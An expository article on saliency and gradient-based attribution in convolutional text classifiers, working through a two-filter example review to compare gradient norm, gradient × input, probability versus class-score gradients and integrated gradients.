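# Saliency and gradient-based attribution in convolutional text classifiers

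## How a convolutional text classifier works and what contribution means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or one of six question types for a question. A convolutional text classifier is a neural network that does this with small pattern detectors called filters. It slides each filter along the text, keeps only the filter's strongest response, and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these responses. The design comes from computer vision, where convolutional neural networks (CNNs) scan images in much the same way.

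The network outputs a label but no reasons for it. Gradient-based attribution methods try to supply something like a reason afterwards. They work backwards from the class score to the words, using derivatives to give each word a number, called an attribution, for its part in the output. The attributions of all the words make up a saliency map, usually drawn as shading over the text. The simplest method takes one backward pass through the network, which can be done on paper if the network is very small. Interpreting the attributions takes more care, because a word's "part in the output" can be defined in several ways that do not always rank the same word first.

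### From words to a class score

Much later work starts from the one-layer network that Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, trained on seven sentence-classification tasks. Its input is a row of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Kim used ready-made embeddings of 300 numbers each, learned from 100 billion words of Google News. On a set of film reviews, they raised accuracy to 81.0%, from 76.1% with embeddings that started out random. Training can also adjust the embeddings. The nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good" in the ready-made set, presumably because the two words appear in the same contexts, but it becomes "terrible" after the embeddings are adjusted for sentiment.

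A filter of width $h$ covers a window of $h$ neighbouring words. It has a separate list of weights for each place in the window, $w_1$ to $w_h$, and each list is as long as an embedding. Call the embedding of the $i$-th word $x_i$. The filter's response at position $i$ is then a sum of dot products, plus a constant $b$ called the bias:

$$a_i = w_1 \cdot x_i + w_2 \cdot x_{i+1} + \dots + w_h \cdot x_{i+h-1} + b$$

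A text of $n$ words has $n-h+1$ windows of $h$ consecutive words, so the filter produces a list of $n-h+1$ responses, called its feature map. "Position" can therefore mean a place in the text or a place in the feature map, and each position in the feature map covers $h$ positions in the text.

A filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect a phrase wherever it occurs. Tixier (2017) explains in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* that this suits reviews, where it matters that "not" comes before "bad" but hardly matters whether the phrase is in the first line or the last. Programs usually pad short texts to a standard length with all-zero embeddings. Attribution methods often use the same zero vector to represent a missing word.

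Next come two operations that discard information. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero, and global max pooling keeps only the largest response in the feature map. Together they give one number per filter:

$$p = \max\bigl(0,\ \max_i a_i\bigr)$$

Kim applies ReLU to every response and then takes the maximum, while Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, take the maximum first. The result is the same because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Kim used 300 filters, 100 each of widths 3, 4 and 5, so pooling reduced every sentence to 300 numbers, regardless of its length.

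The final linear layer turns these into class scores. With $p_j$ for the pooled response of filter $j$ and $v_{cj}$ for the weight that class $c$ gives it,

$$S_c = \sum_j v_{cj}\, p_j + v_{c0}$$

where $v_{c0}$ is another bias. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. When there are only two classes, a single score $S$ is enough, with the probability $1/(1+e^{-S})$. As Tixier shows, this is softmax with the other class's score held at zero.

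The pooling step determines most of what attribution can and cannot do with this network. Jacovi and colleagues observe that a window no filter pools has no influence on the decision. The response of a pooled window is a sum with one term per word, $w_k \cdot x$, so each word's share of it is exact. Once we know which windows supplied the maxima, the class score is therefore a weighted sum of embeddings, with little ambiguity about what each word contributes. Attribution is difficult because changing the words can change which windows supply the maxima.

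### Where convolutional classifiers stand now

In 2014 Kim's networks improved on the best published results in four of the seven tasks. Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each word to the others in the text, have since overtaken them in accuracy. In *Enhancing Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (2026), transformers outperformed both CNNs and LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. Since November 2023 the Kentucky Cancer Registry has filtered incoming pathology reports with a network built on self-attention. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, by Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), reports that this design outperformed CNNs. Specialised classifiers like these are still useful now that large language models exist. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), fine-tuned transformers of the BERT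 family did as well as or better than prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, with less delay and at lower cost, though neither of those two large models is current any more.

CNNs are still used mainly where speed or size matters. In *Distilling Multilingual Transformers into CNNs for Scalable Intent Classification* (2022), Amazon's Fetahu, Veeragouni and colleagues trained CNNs to imitate transformers because the transformers were too slow for a voice assistant. In *Minerva* (2026), Alam, Piplai and colleagues train language models for computer-security work partly on short explanations that the models write during training. Rule-based checks screen these explanations for leaked answers and poor quality, and a text CNN scores them separately.

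Researchers also occasionally claim that a CNN still wins outright. *Towards Intelligent Legal Document Analysis* (2026) reports 97.26% accuracy for a CNN on case-law texts and 97.12% for a fine-tuned BERT with 110 million parameters. The CNN's lead amounts to nine documents in a test set of about 6,250, and BERT was slightly ahead on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms (96.88% to 96.82%). It is fairer to call this a tie, though matching a much larger model still counts in the CNN's favor. Other work uses CNNs as baselines, such as *Linguistically Informed Graph Model and Semantic Contrastive Learning* (2026), which lists them in the same table as GPT-5.2 for Korean short texts. Part of the general case for small classifiers is that they use less energy. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), energy consumption for the same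 task varied by six orders of magnitude, and the most accurate model was a linear one on top of pre-trained sentence embeddings.

### A five-word review

A network with two filters can show most of what happens in one with 300. In this example, each word in the review "great cast superb but slow" has an embedding of two numbers: great (2, 0), cast (0, 1), superb (1.8, 0), but (0, 0.5), slow (−1.5, 0). The first number places the word on a scale from criticism to praise, and the second is above zero for the two neutral words.

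Both filters have width 2 and no bias. Filter A has the weights (1, 0) for the first word of its window and (0, 0.5) for the second, so it responds to praise followed by a neutral word. Filter B has the weights (0, 0) for the first word and (−1, 0) for the second, so it ignores the first word and responds to criticism in the second. For the window "great cast", filter A outputs 1 × 2 from "great" plus 0.5 × 1 from "cast", for a total of 2.5. The feature maps are as follows.

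| Position in the feature map | Window | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great cast | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | cast superb | 0 | −1.8 |
| 3 | superb but | 2.05 | 0 |
| 4 | but slow | 0 | 1.5 |

Max pooling keeps 2.5 from filter A and 1.5 from filter B. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone. The final layer has no bias either, and it counts filter A for the positive class and filter B against it:

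$$S = p_A - 0.8\, p_B = 2.5 - 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.3$$

With the negative class's score held at zero, that gives a probability of about 0.79 that the review is positive. The window "superb but" came close, at 2.05, yet did not affect the score.

### Three things "which word mattered?" can mean

Someone who wants to know which word mattered may want the word's sensitivity, which is how far the score would move if the word's embedding changed a little. A derivative measures this. For "great" it is 1, since raising the first number in its embedding by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01. For "slow" it is 0.8, and for "cast" it is 0.5, through the second number in its embedding. For "superb" it is 0, because filter A pooled a different window and a small change to the embedding of "superb" would not make the filter pool its window instead.

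The person may instead want to know the word's share, which is how much of the current score of 1.3 the word supplies. "Great" supplies 2.0 of filter A's 2.5, "cast" supplies the other 0.5, and "slow" subtracts 1.2. These three shares add up to the score.

A word's share of the score is easy to confuse with the score's sensitivity to that word, and both happen to rank the words in this sentence in the same order. If we replace "slow" with a milder word, "unhurried", and give it the embedding (−0.1, 0), the rankings differ. The score is as sensitive to "unhurried" as it was to "slow", at 0.8 compared with 0.5 for "cast". But "unhurried" lowers the score by only 0.08, while "cast" raises it by 0.5, so "unhurried" ranks above "cast" by sensitivity but below it by share.

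*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. Suppose that capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds $10 in the second investment, compared with $1.05 in the first. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Both ways of ranking the investments are correct, and which is useful depends on whether the investor is deciding where to put more money or explaining the final total.

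Sensitivity and contribution can differ completely. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of CNNs in geoscience, considers the sine of one input plus the cosine of another, with both inputs at zero. The output has a slope of one in the sine's input, which contributes nothing to it, and a slope of zero in the cosine's input, which contributes everything. The units also differ, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) judges plain gradients unsuitable for explaining individual effects on a prediction. In its regression example, they gave every input with a linear effect a relevance of about one.

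The remaining sense of contribution is removal, or how much the score changes when a word is taken out. If we replace "great" with zeros and rerun the network, filter A's response to the opening window drops to 0.5. The pooled response then comes from "superb but", at 2.05, so the score falls only 0.45, from 1.3 to 0.85, even though "great" supplied 2.0. Removing "cast" instead also lowers the score by 0.45, because "superb but" again becomes the maximum, so the two words tie despite their very unequal shares. "Great" matters most by sensitivity and by share, but removing "slow" changes the score most, raising it by 1.2, because filter B's pooled response becomes zero.

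"Superb" scores zero in all three senses, even though it is why removing "great" lowers the class score so little. No method that scores words one at a time in any of these senses can show this effect.

One difficulty with removal is choosing what to put in the word's place. The usual baseline (the input that represents absence) is zeros, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists having to set such reference values among the main drawbacks of switching features off. Deleting the word outright needs no baseline, but it creates new windows. Without "cast", for example, the filters process "great superb", a pair that was not in the review. Sensitivity also needs no baseline, but it covers only tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the standard counterexample, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat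 part the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire rise.

The literature often sorts these meanings into "local" and "global", but the words are best avoided because sources define them differently. Ancona and colleagues call a method local if it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts both as local explanations because they concern a single input. Others use "global" for how much a model relies on a feature to classify samples correctly, as *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) does. This last meaning describes a model over many examples, so a word can matter a great deal in one review but hardly affect accuracy on ten thousand.

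### From image saliency to text

Saliency maps began with images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, which one backward pass computes. Large values mark the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010. They also showed that the maps carry information about where objects are by using them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where a network trained without object locations reached 46.4% error,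 against 29.9% for the winner. A year later, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) applied the idea to text, with a modified scoring formula, in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*. Their network built sentence embeddings from words and a document embedding from sentences, so they could rank both words and sentences. They summarised film reviews by keeping the top-ranked sentences. The method suits text less naturally than images because words are discrete and pixels are continuous, a difference that Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but a slight change to the embedding of "great" usually gives a vector that belongs to no word.

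### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whichever meaning of contribution one uses, an attribution can be good in two ways. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model did, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

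Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether a map matches the model's computation, and if they understood the computation they would not need the map. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the maps reflected the model's reasoning. Ancona and colleagues add that when a map looks wrong, it is hard to know whether the attribution method is at fault or the model really is relying on something silly.

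Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs, and one counterexample proves little. They would rather judge faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or even for a single input. They also note that saliency maps assume the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which other researchers have questioned with good reason. The assumption fails for the five-word review, where the effect of removing "great" depends on whether "superb" is present.

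The review also shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ in a network with two filters. Almost any reader would accept a map that shades "great" and "superb" for praise and "slow" for criticism, but it would be wrong about "superb", which contributed nothing to the score. A faithful map of the shares leaves "superb" blank and gives some of the credit to "cast".

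## Scoring words with the gradient

Gradient methods rank the words of a text in six steps:

1. Run the network on the text (the forward pass) and note which window each filter pools.
2. Choose the class to explain.
3. Choose the output to differentiate, such as the class score or the probability.
4. Run one backward pass from this output to the embeddings. This gives each word a gradient, a list of derivatives as long as its embedding.
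5. Reduce each gradient to one number.
6. Sort the words by that number.

The two passes are mechanical. The class, the output and the reduction are matters of choice, and different choices can put different words first.

### The backward pass

The backward pass uses backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. It applies the chain rule to one operation at a time, starting from the output. In the one-layer text network, the derivative of the class score with respect to the pooled response of filter $j$ is simply the weight $v_{cj}$. ReLU passes this derivative on if the response was above zero and blocks it otherwise. Max pooling, as Simonyan and colleagues describe, sends all of it to the position in the feature map that supplied the maximum. The filter then multiplies it by its weights for each place in the window. If filter $j$ pooled the window that starts at word $m_j$,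 the gradient at word $i$ is

$$g_i = \sum_{j:\ p_j > 0} v_{cj}\, w_{j,\,i-m_j+1}$$

where $w_{j,k}$ stands for filter $j$'s weights for the $k$-th word of its window, and counts as zero when word $i$ lies outside the window.

In the review "great cast superb but slow", filter A pooled "great cast" and has a weight of 1 in the score, so "great" gets the gradient (1, 0) and "cast" gets (0, 0.5). Filter B pooled "but slow" and has a weight of −0.8, so "slow" gets −0.8 × (−1, 0) = (0.8, 0). "But" gets (0, 0) because filter B's weights for the first word of its window are zero, and "superb" gets (0, 0) because neither pooled window contains it. One backward pass gives the gradients for every word, however long the review is, whereas measuring the effect of removing each word takes a separate forward pass per word.

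### What the gradient estimates

The case for using these numbers rests on a first-order Taylor expansion. Suppose we change each embedding $x_i$ by some amount $\Delta_i$, and do it gradually, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The score along the way is $\varphi(t) = S(x + t\Delta)$, and by the chain rule its slope at the start is $\sum_i g_i \cdot \Delta_i$. If the slope stayed the same all the way, we would end up at

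$$S(x + \Delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i \cdot \Delta_i$$

The effect on the score depends on how we change a word's embedding. If the embedding can move a short distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction, the score changes by at most about $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$, where $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is the length of the gradient. The gradient norm method ranks words by this length. If we instead remove the word by setting its embedding to zero, then $\Delta_i = -x_i$ and the score drops by about $g_i \cdot x_i$, a dot product called gradient × input.

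The estimate assumes a constant slope, so it can be wrong when the slope changes. For a smooth network, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the error of the removal estimate as $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between the original input and the altered one. In a network built from ReLU and max pooling, the score is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The estimate is then exact until some filter pools a different window or its ReLU switches on or off, after which it can be badly wrong. For "slow", gradient × input gives −1.2, and removing the word raises the score by exactly 1.2. For "great", it gives 2, but removing the word lowers the score by only 0.45.

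The error from pooling has a predictable direction. When a filter counts in favour of the class, removing a word never lowers that filter's contribution by more than gradient × input estimates, because another window can only reduce the loss. For a filter that counts against the class, the inequality is reversed.

### Class score or probability

People usually explain the class that the network predicts, as Simonyan and colleagues did for images. With two classes, explaining the other class's probability only flips the signs, because whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. This doesn't always hold for class scores. In the example, the negative class's score is always zero, so its gradient is zero for every word and can't be used to rank them.

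Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score rather than the class probability. They based this choice on a related experiment, in which they generated images to make an output as large as possible. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the images to show only the class in question. When they maximized the probability instead, the images were less distinct.

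The derivative of the softmax function shows how the two outputs differ. In the notation of Lerma and Lucas (2023), whose paper *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* compares them, $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $k = c$ and 0 otherwise, and

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_k} = P_c\,(\delta_{ck} - P_k), \qquad \nabla P_c = P_c \sum_k (\delta_{ck} - P_k)\,\nabla S_k$$

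With two classes, write $p$ for the probability of class 1, so that class 2 has probability $1-p$. Then

$$\nabla p = p\,\bigl[(1-p)\nabla S_1 - (1-p)\nabla S_2\bigr] = p(1-p)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the network becomes confident. It is 0.168 at the example's score of 1.3, but 0.0025 at a score of 6, where the probability is 0.998. This is the "vanishing gradient" that Lerma and Lucas give as a reason against using probabilities with some methods. The factor doesn't change how words rank within a text, because it is the same for every word. It does affect comparisons across texts, since the same word gets a much smaller number in a review that the network classifies with high confidence. In extreme cases the computer rounds the gradients to zero.

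The gradient of the other class's score, $\nabla S_2$, can change the order of the words. Suppose we rebuild the example with two separate scores, $p_A$ for the positive class and $0.8\,p_B$ for the negative class. The difference between them is still 1.3, and the rebuilt network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every text. But the gradient of the positive class's score is now zero at "slow", which affects only the negative class's score. A saliency map computed from the positive class's score therefore leaves "slow" blank in the rebuilt network but marks it strongly in the old one. A map computed from the probability is the same for both.

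This is an instance of a general weakness. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function of the input to all of them changes every score's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that the gradient of an individual class score is meaningless on its own, though it leaves open why such gradients look as sensible as they do in practice. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same term to all the scores of an image classifier, making them depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. This strongly distorts heatmaps computed from the class scores but does not change those computed from the probabilities. Such deliberate tampering does not show how large the shared part of the scores is in unmodified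 networks, but the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to keep that part small.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability. For a correctly classified text, the gradient of this logarithm is the gradient of the training loss with the sign reversed. In preliminary tests on images, they mostly saw no noticeable difference between the logarithm and the plain probability. With a single backward pass, both give the same ranking of words, because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$ divides every word's gradient by the same number.

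Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, found that the class score did about as well as the probability or better in most of their tests. The main exception was two-class sentiment on Yelp reviews, where the probability often did better. They suspect that training on only two classes does little to make a network keep each class's evidence in its own score. In the rebuilt example, "slow" is evidence against the positive class but does not enter that class's score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, saw little difference between the two outputs for methods that use a single gradient. Their two-class models computed the probability from a single score, so there was no rival score and the formula predicts the same ranking either way.

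For two classes, the difference $S_1 - S_2$ is a sensible default. It includes the evidence for the other class, is unaffected by anything added to both scores, and has a gradient that does not shrink as confidence grows. A single-score network like the one in the example already computes it. With more classes, someone has to choose which ones to compare against. The probability's gradient makes this choice automatically. As *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows for image heatmaps, it compares the chosen class with every other class and weights each comparison by the other class's probability. If a topic classifier splits most of its probability between medicine and electronics, this gradient will mostly highlight words that separate those two topics.

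### From a gradient to one number

The gradient for a 300-number word embedding also has 300 numbers, but ranking words requires a single score for each word. Sun and colleagues list two ways to compute this score, the norm of the gradient and the absolute value of its dot product with the embedding. Other researchers average the gradient's entries or their absolute values.

The norm and the mean absolute value both measure a gradient's size, not its direction. They can rank gradients differently. For example, (1, 0) has a larger norm than (0.6, 0.6) but a smaller mean absolute value, 0.5 against 0.6. Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between the two measures hardly mattered in practice.

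The plain mean is harder to defend. A gradient of (1, −1) averages to zero, even though the score depends on the word. The mean also depends on the sign of each embedding dimension, which is arbitrary. In the example, the first number runs from criticism to praise, but it could equally well run the other way. If we flip its sign in every embedding and every filter, the network computes the same scores, but the plain means change from 0.5 for "great", 0.4 for "slow" and 0.25 for "cast" to −0.5, −0.4 and 0.25. This moves "cast" from third place to first. The norm does not change, and neither does gradient × input, because the embedding and the gradient both change sign in that dimension.

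Gradient × input can be computed entry by entry, multiplying each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient. The sum of these products is the dot product. Software often returns the products themselves, and some researchers then take their mean. With $d$ numbers in each embedding,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{ik}\, g_{ik} = \frac{1}{d}\,(x_i \cdot g_i)$$

Since $d$ is the same for every word, this mean ranks words exactly as the dot product does. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested the mean in a comparison that included a text CNN. They found it among the weaker methods overall and conjectured that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. But dividing by $d$ doesn't change the ranking, so smoothing can't explain weak results on tests that use only the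 ranking. The likelier cause is that the mean keeps the signs of the products. Positive and negative products within a word cancel, and words that count against the class go to the bottom of the list, whereas the norm of the same products would put them near the top.

The norm and the dot product give different pictures of the five-word review:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
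|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| cast | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| superb | (1.8, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| but | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| slow | (−1.5, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | −1.2 |

In the last two columns, the norms are the sensitivities from the first section, and the dot products are the shares. The norm of 0.8 for "slow" means that changing the word would strongly affect the score. The gradient points towards a higher first number, so the score would rise if the word were less critical. The embedding points the opposite way, so the dot product is negative and the word lowers the score by 1.2. On a map of norms, "slow" is shaded nearly as darkly as "great" and in the same colour, so a reader could easily take both for evidence of a positive review. The norm does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and Poerner and colleagues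 assume that this is why it did poorly in their tests.

Taking the absolute value of the dot product also discards the sign, but it can rank words differently from the norm, as the example of "unhurried" showed.

### When the contributions add up to the score

The last column of the table sums to 1.3, the class score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that this holds for any ReLU network without biases. If we multiply all the embeddings by a positive number $k$, every filter response grows by the same factor, ReLU and max pooling keep the same responses as before, and the score becomes $k$ times as large:

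$$S(kx) = k\,S(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives $\sum_i g_i \cdot x_i = S(x)$. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the same near-linearity is probably why the dot product worked well on their CNNs.

Real networks have biases, and these take a share of the score that belongs to no word. For the one-layer network the full account is

$$S_c = \sum_i g_i \cdot x_i + \sum_{j:\ p_j > 0} v_{cj}\, b_j + v_{c0}$$

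If filter A had a bias of 0.3, the score would be 1.6, but the words' contributions would still sum to 1.3. A curved activation function, such as tanh, also makes the score differ from the sum.

The division between words and biases also depends on where the zero vector lies. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this with two networks for handwritten digits that make identical predictions, one from pixels between 0 and 1 and the other from the same pixels shifted to between −1 and 0. Plain gradients are the same for both, but gradient × input is not. The same can happen with embeddings. Suppose we add 1 to the first number of every embedding in the example and cancel the effect with a bias of −1 in filter A and +1 in filter B. The scores and gradients stay the same, but "great" now contributes 3, "cast" 0.5 and "slow" −0.4, so "slow" has dropped below "cast" by absolute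 value. Gradient × input is therefore meaningful only to the extent that a zero embedding is a good stand-in for a missing word. The norm avoids this problem because it does not use the embedding.

### Early uses on film reviews

*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) derives the dot product differently, by taking the derivative with respect to the word itself rather than only its embedding. A network can represent a word as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every word in the vocabulary (29,493 in this paper), with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the table of embeddings by this vector selects the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the entry that holds the 1 is the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. Gradient × input therefore also measures sensitivity,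 but to the amount of the word present rather than to its position in the embedding space.

They used the loss as the output to differentiate. To make it as large as possible, they inverted the network's prediction and gave the loss function the result as the correct label. With two classes, if the inverted label is the other class, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$ and its gradient is $p\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$. This is useful because the factor $p$ approaches 1 as the network grows confident, whereas using the predicted class as the label would give a factor of size $1-p$, which approaches zero.

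They scored sentences the same way, by taking the dot product of each sentence's embedding and the gradient at that embedding. To test the ranking without human annotators, they trained a separate Naïve Bayes classifier, a simple word-based model, on 25,000 full film reviews from IMDB, then used it to classify extracts from 25,000 other reviews. If the extracts contained the sentences that matter for sentiment, the classifier's accuracy should not fall much.

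| Sentences kept | Ranked by the CNN's saliency | Ranked by a shallow network's saliency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 82.74% | 81.98% | 79.79% |
| Top 20% | 82.84% | 79.70% | 73.20% |
| Two sentences | 81.71% | 80.39% | 74.48% |

The classifier reached 83.04% accuracy on full reviews, so discarding four fifths of the sentences lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Keeping just the first and last sentences, a common rule of thumb, lowered it to 68.62%, probably because many reviews open with the plot or with where the reviewer saw the film. In the earlier version of this work by Denil and colleagues, keeping the best half of the sentences raised accuracy from 83.03% to 83.53%.

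The result is good evidence that the top-ranked sentences carry sentiment. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the classifier tested on the extracts was not the network that ranked the sentences. A ranking could pass this test by selecting opinionated sentences that had little effect on the CNN's output. The experiment also does not show that the dot product was the right reduction. The shallow network used the same saliency technique, so its lower figures reflect a weaker model, and Denil and colleagues did not try the norm on their own CNN.

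The formula, gradient × input, has stayed in use longer than the network. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) credits it to Denil and colleagues and uses it as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) evaluates both gradient × input and plain gradients, and finds that both do well on one of its measures.

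Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, scored words by the norm of the gradient, reasoning that the word with the steepest slope affects the prediction most. Hechtlinger reported finding no earlier use of derivatives for interpretation, although Denil and colleagues had used them to rank words in the same set of reviews two years before. The network was close to the one-layer design described here and reached 89.2% accuracy. It used reviews cut to 400 words, a vocabulary of 5,000, embeddings of 50 numbers, 250 filters of width 3, max pooling and a linear classifier.

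Hechtlinger lists the top-ranked words for several reviews, each with the next two words to complete a window. Many of these windows make immediate sense, such as "fantastic film total" in a positive review. In a negative one, "dull" appears in three of the four top windows, once in each position the filter covers. Others are odder, such as "ape was outstanding", where the top-ranked word is "ape". The four top windows of the positive review also include "unconvincing i can't", which looks like evidence for the opposite class, as expected from a score without a sign. The paper offers these lists as illustrations and does not test the CNN's ranking numerically.

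Hechtlinger also tested a second network, which ignored word order and took a 1 or a 0 for each word in the vocabulary, depending on whether the review contained it. For a word that is present, the input is 1, so the gradient and gradient × input are equal. The highest average over the test reviews was 0.096, for "excellent", and the lowest was −0.160, for "worst". Hechtlinger then classified each review by adding up the averages of its words and checking whether the total was above zero. This agreed with the network on 24,907 of 25,000 reviews, so the network had learned something very close to a fixed list of word weights, despite having two hidden layers. A CNN with max pooling is harder to summarise in this way, because a word's gradient depends on what else is in the review. "Superb" has a gradient of zero in "great cast superb but slow", but if we delete the first two words, its gradient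 becomes (1, 0), the same as that of "great" in the full review.

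## Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Gradient × input has two faults. It assigns a word zero contribution where small changes to the word's embedding don't change the score, and in a network with biases the words' contributions need not add up to the score. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all try to account for the whole score. On a one-layer text classifier they are fairly similar to gradient × input, and differ from it mainly in how they treat the biases.

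### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method moves every embedding in a straight line from a baseline $\bar x_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ and averages the gradient along the way. If $g_i(\cdot)$ is the gradient at word $i$ for a given set of embeddings, the word's attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\cdot\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(\bar x + \alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

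The Taylor estimate assumed a constant slope. Integrated gradients use the average slope instead, so nothing is left over:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S(x) - S(\bar x)$$

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the score's slope along the path is $\sum_i g_i \cdot (x_i - \bar x_i)$. It also fixes the plain gradient's failure where a function is flat. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the plain gradient is zero at an input twice as large as the value where the flat part begins. The path to that input covers the whole rise, so the input gets an attribution of 1.

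In practice, a program computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and takes the mean. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Each point requires a forward and backward pass, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in scores, as completeness requires, the program needs more points.

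One of their demonstrations used Kim's text CNN, trained to predict what type of answer a question calls for. The attributions picked out "how many" and "total number" as plausible signs of a numerical answer, but also "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which makes no sense. The second finding is arguably more useful because it points to a quirk of the training data, but they inspected the highlighted words without testing whether the network relied on them.

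### Integrated gradients without biases

For the two-filter network, which has no biases, integrated gradients and gradient × input both give 2, 0.5 and −1.2. Along the path from all-zero embeddings, the embeddings of "great cast superb but slow" are multiplied by $\alpha$. Filter A's responses become $2.5\alpha$, 0, $2.05\alpha$ and 0, so it pools "great cast" for every $\alpha$ above zero. Filter B pools "but slow" at $1.5\alpha$. Both filters stay on, so each word's gradient is the same at every point on the path and averaging doesn't change it.

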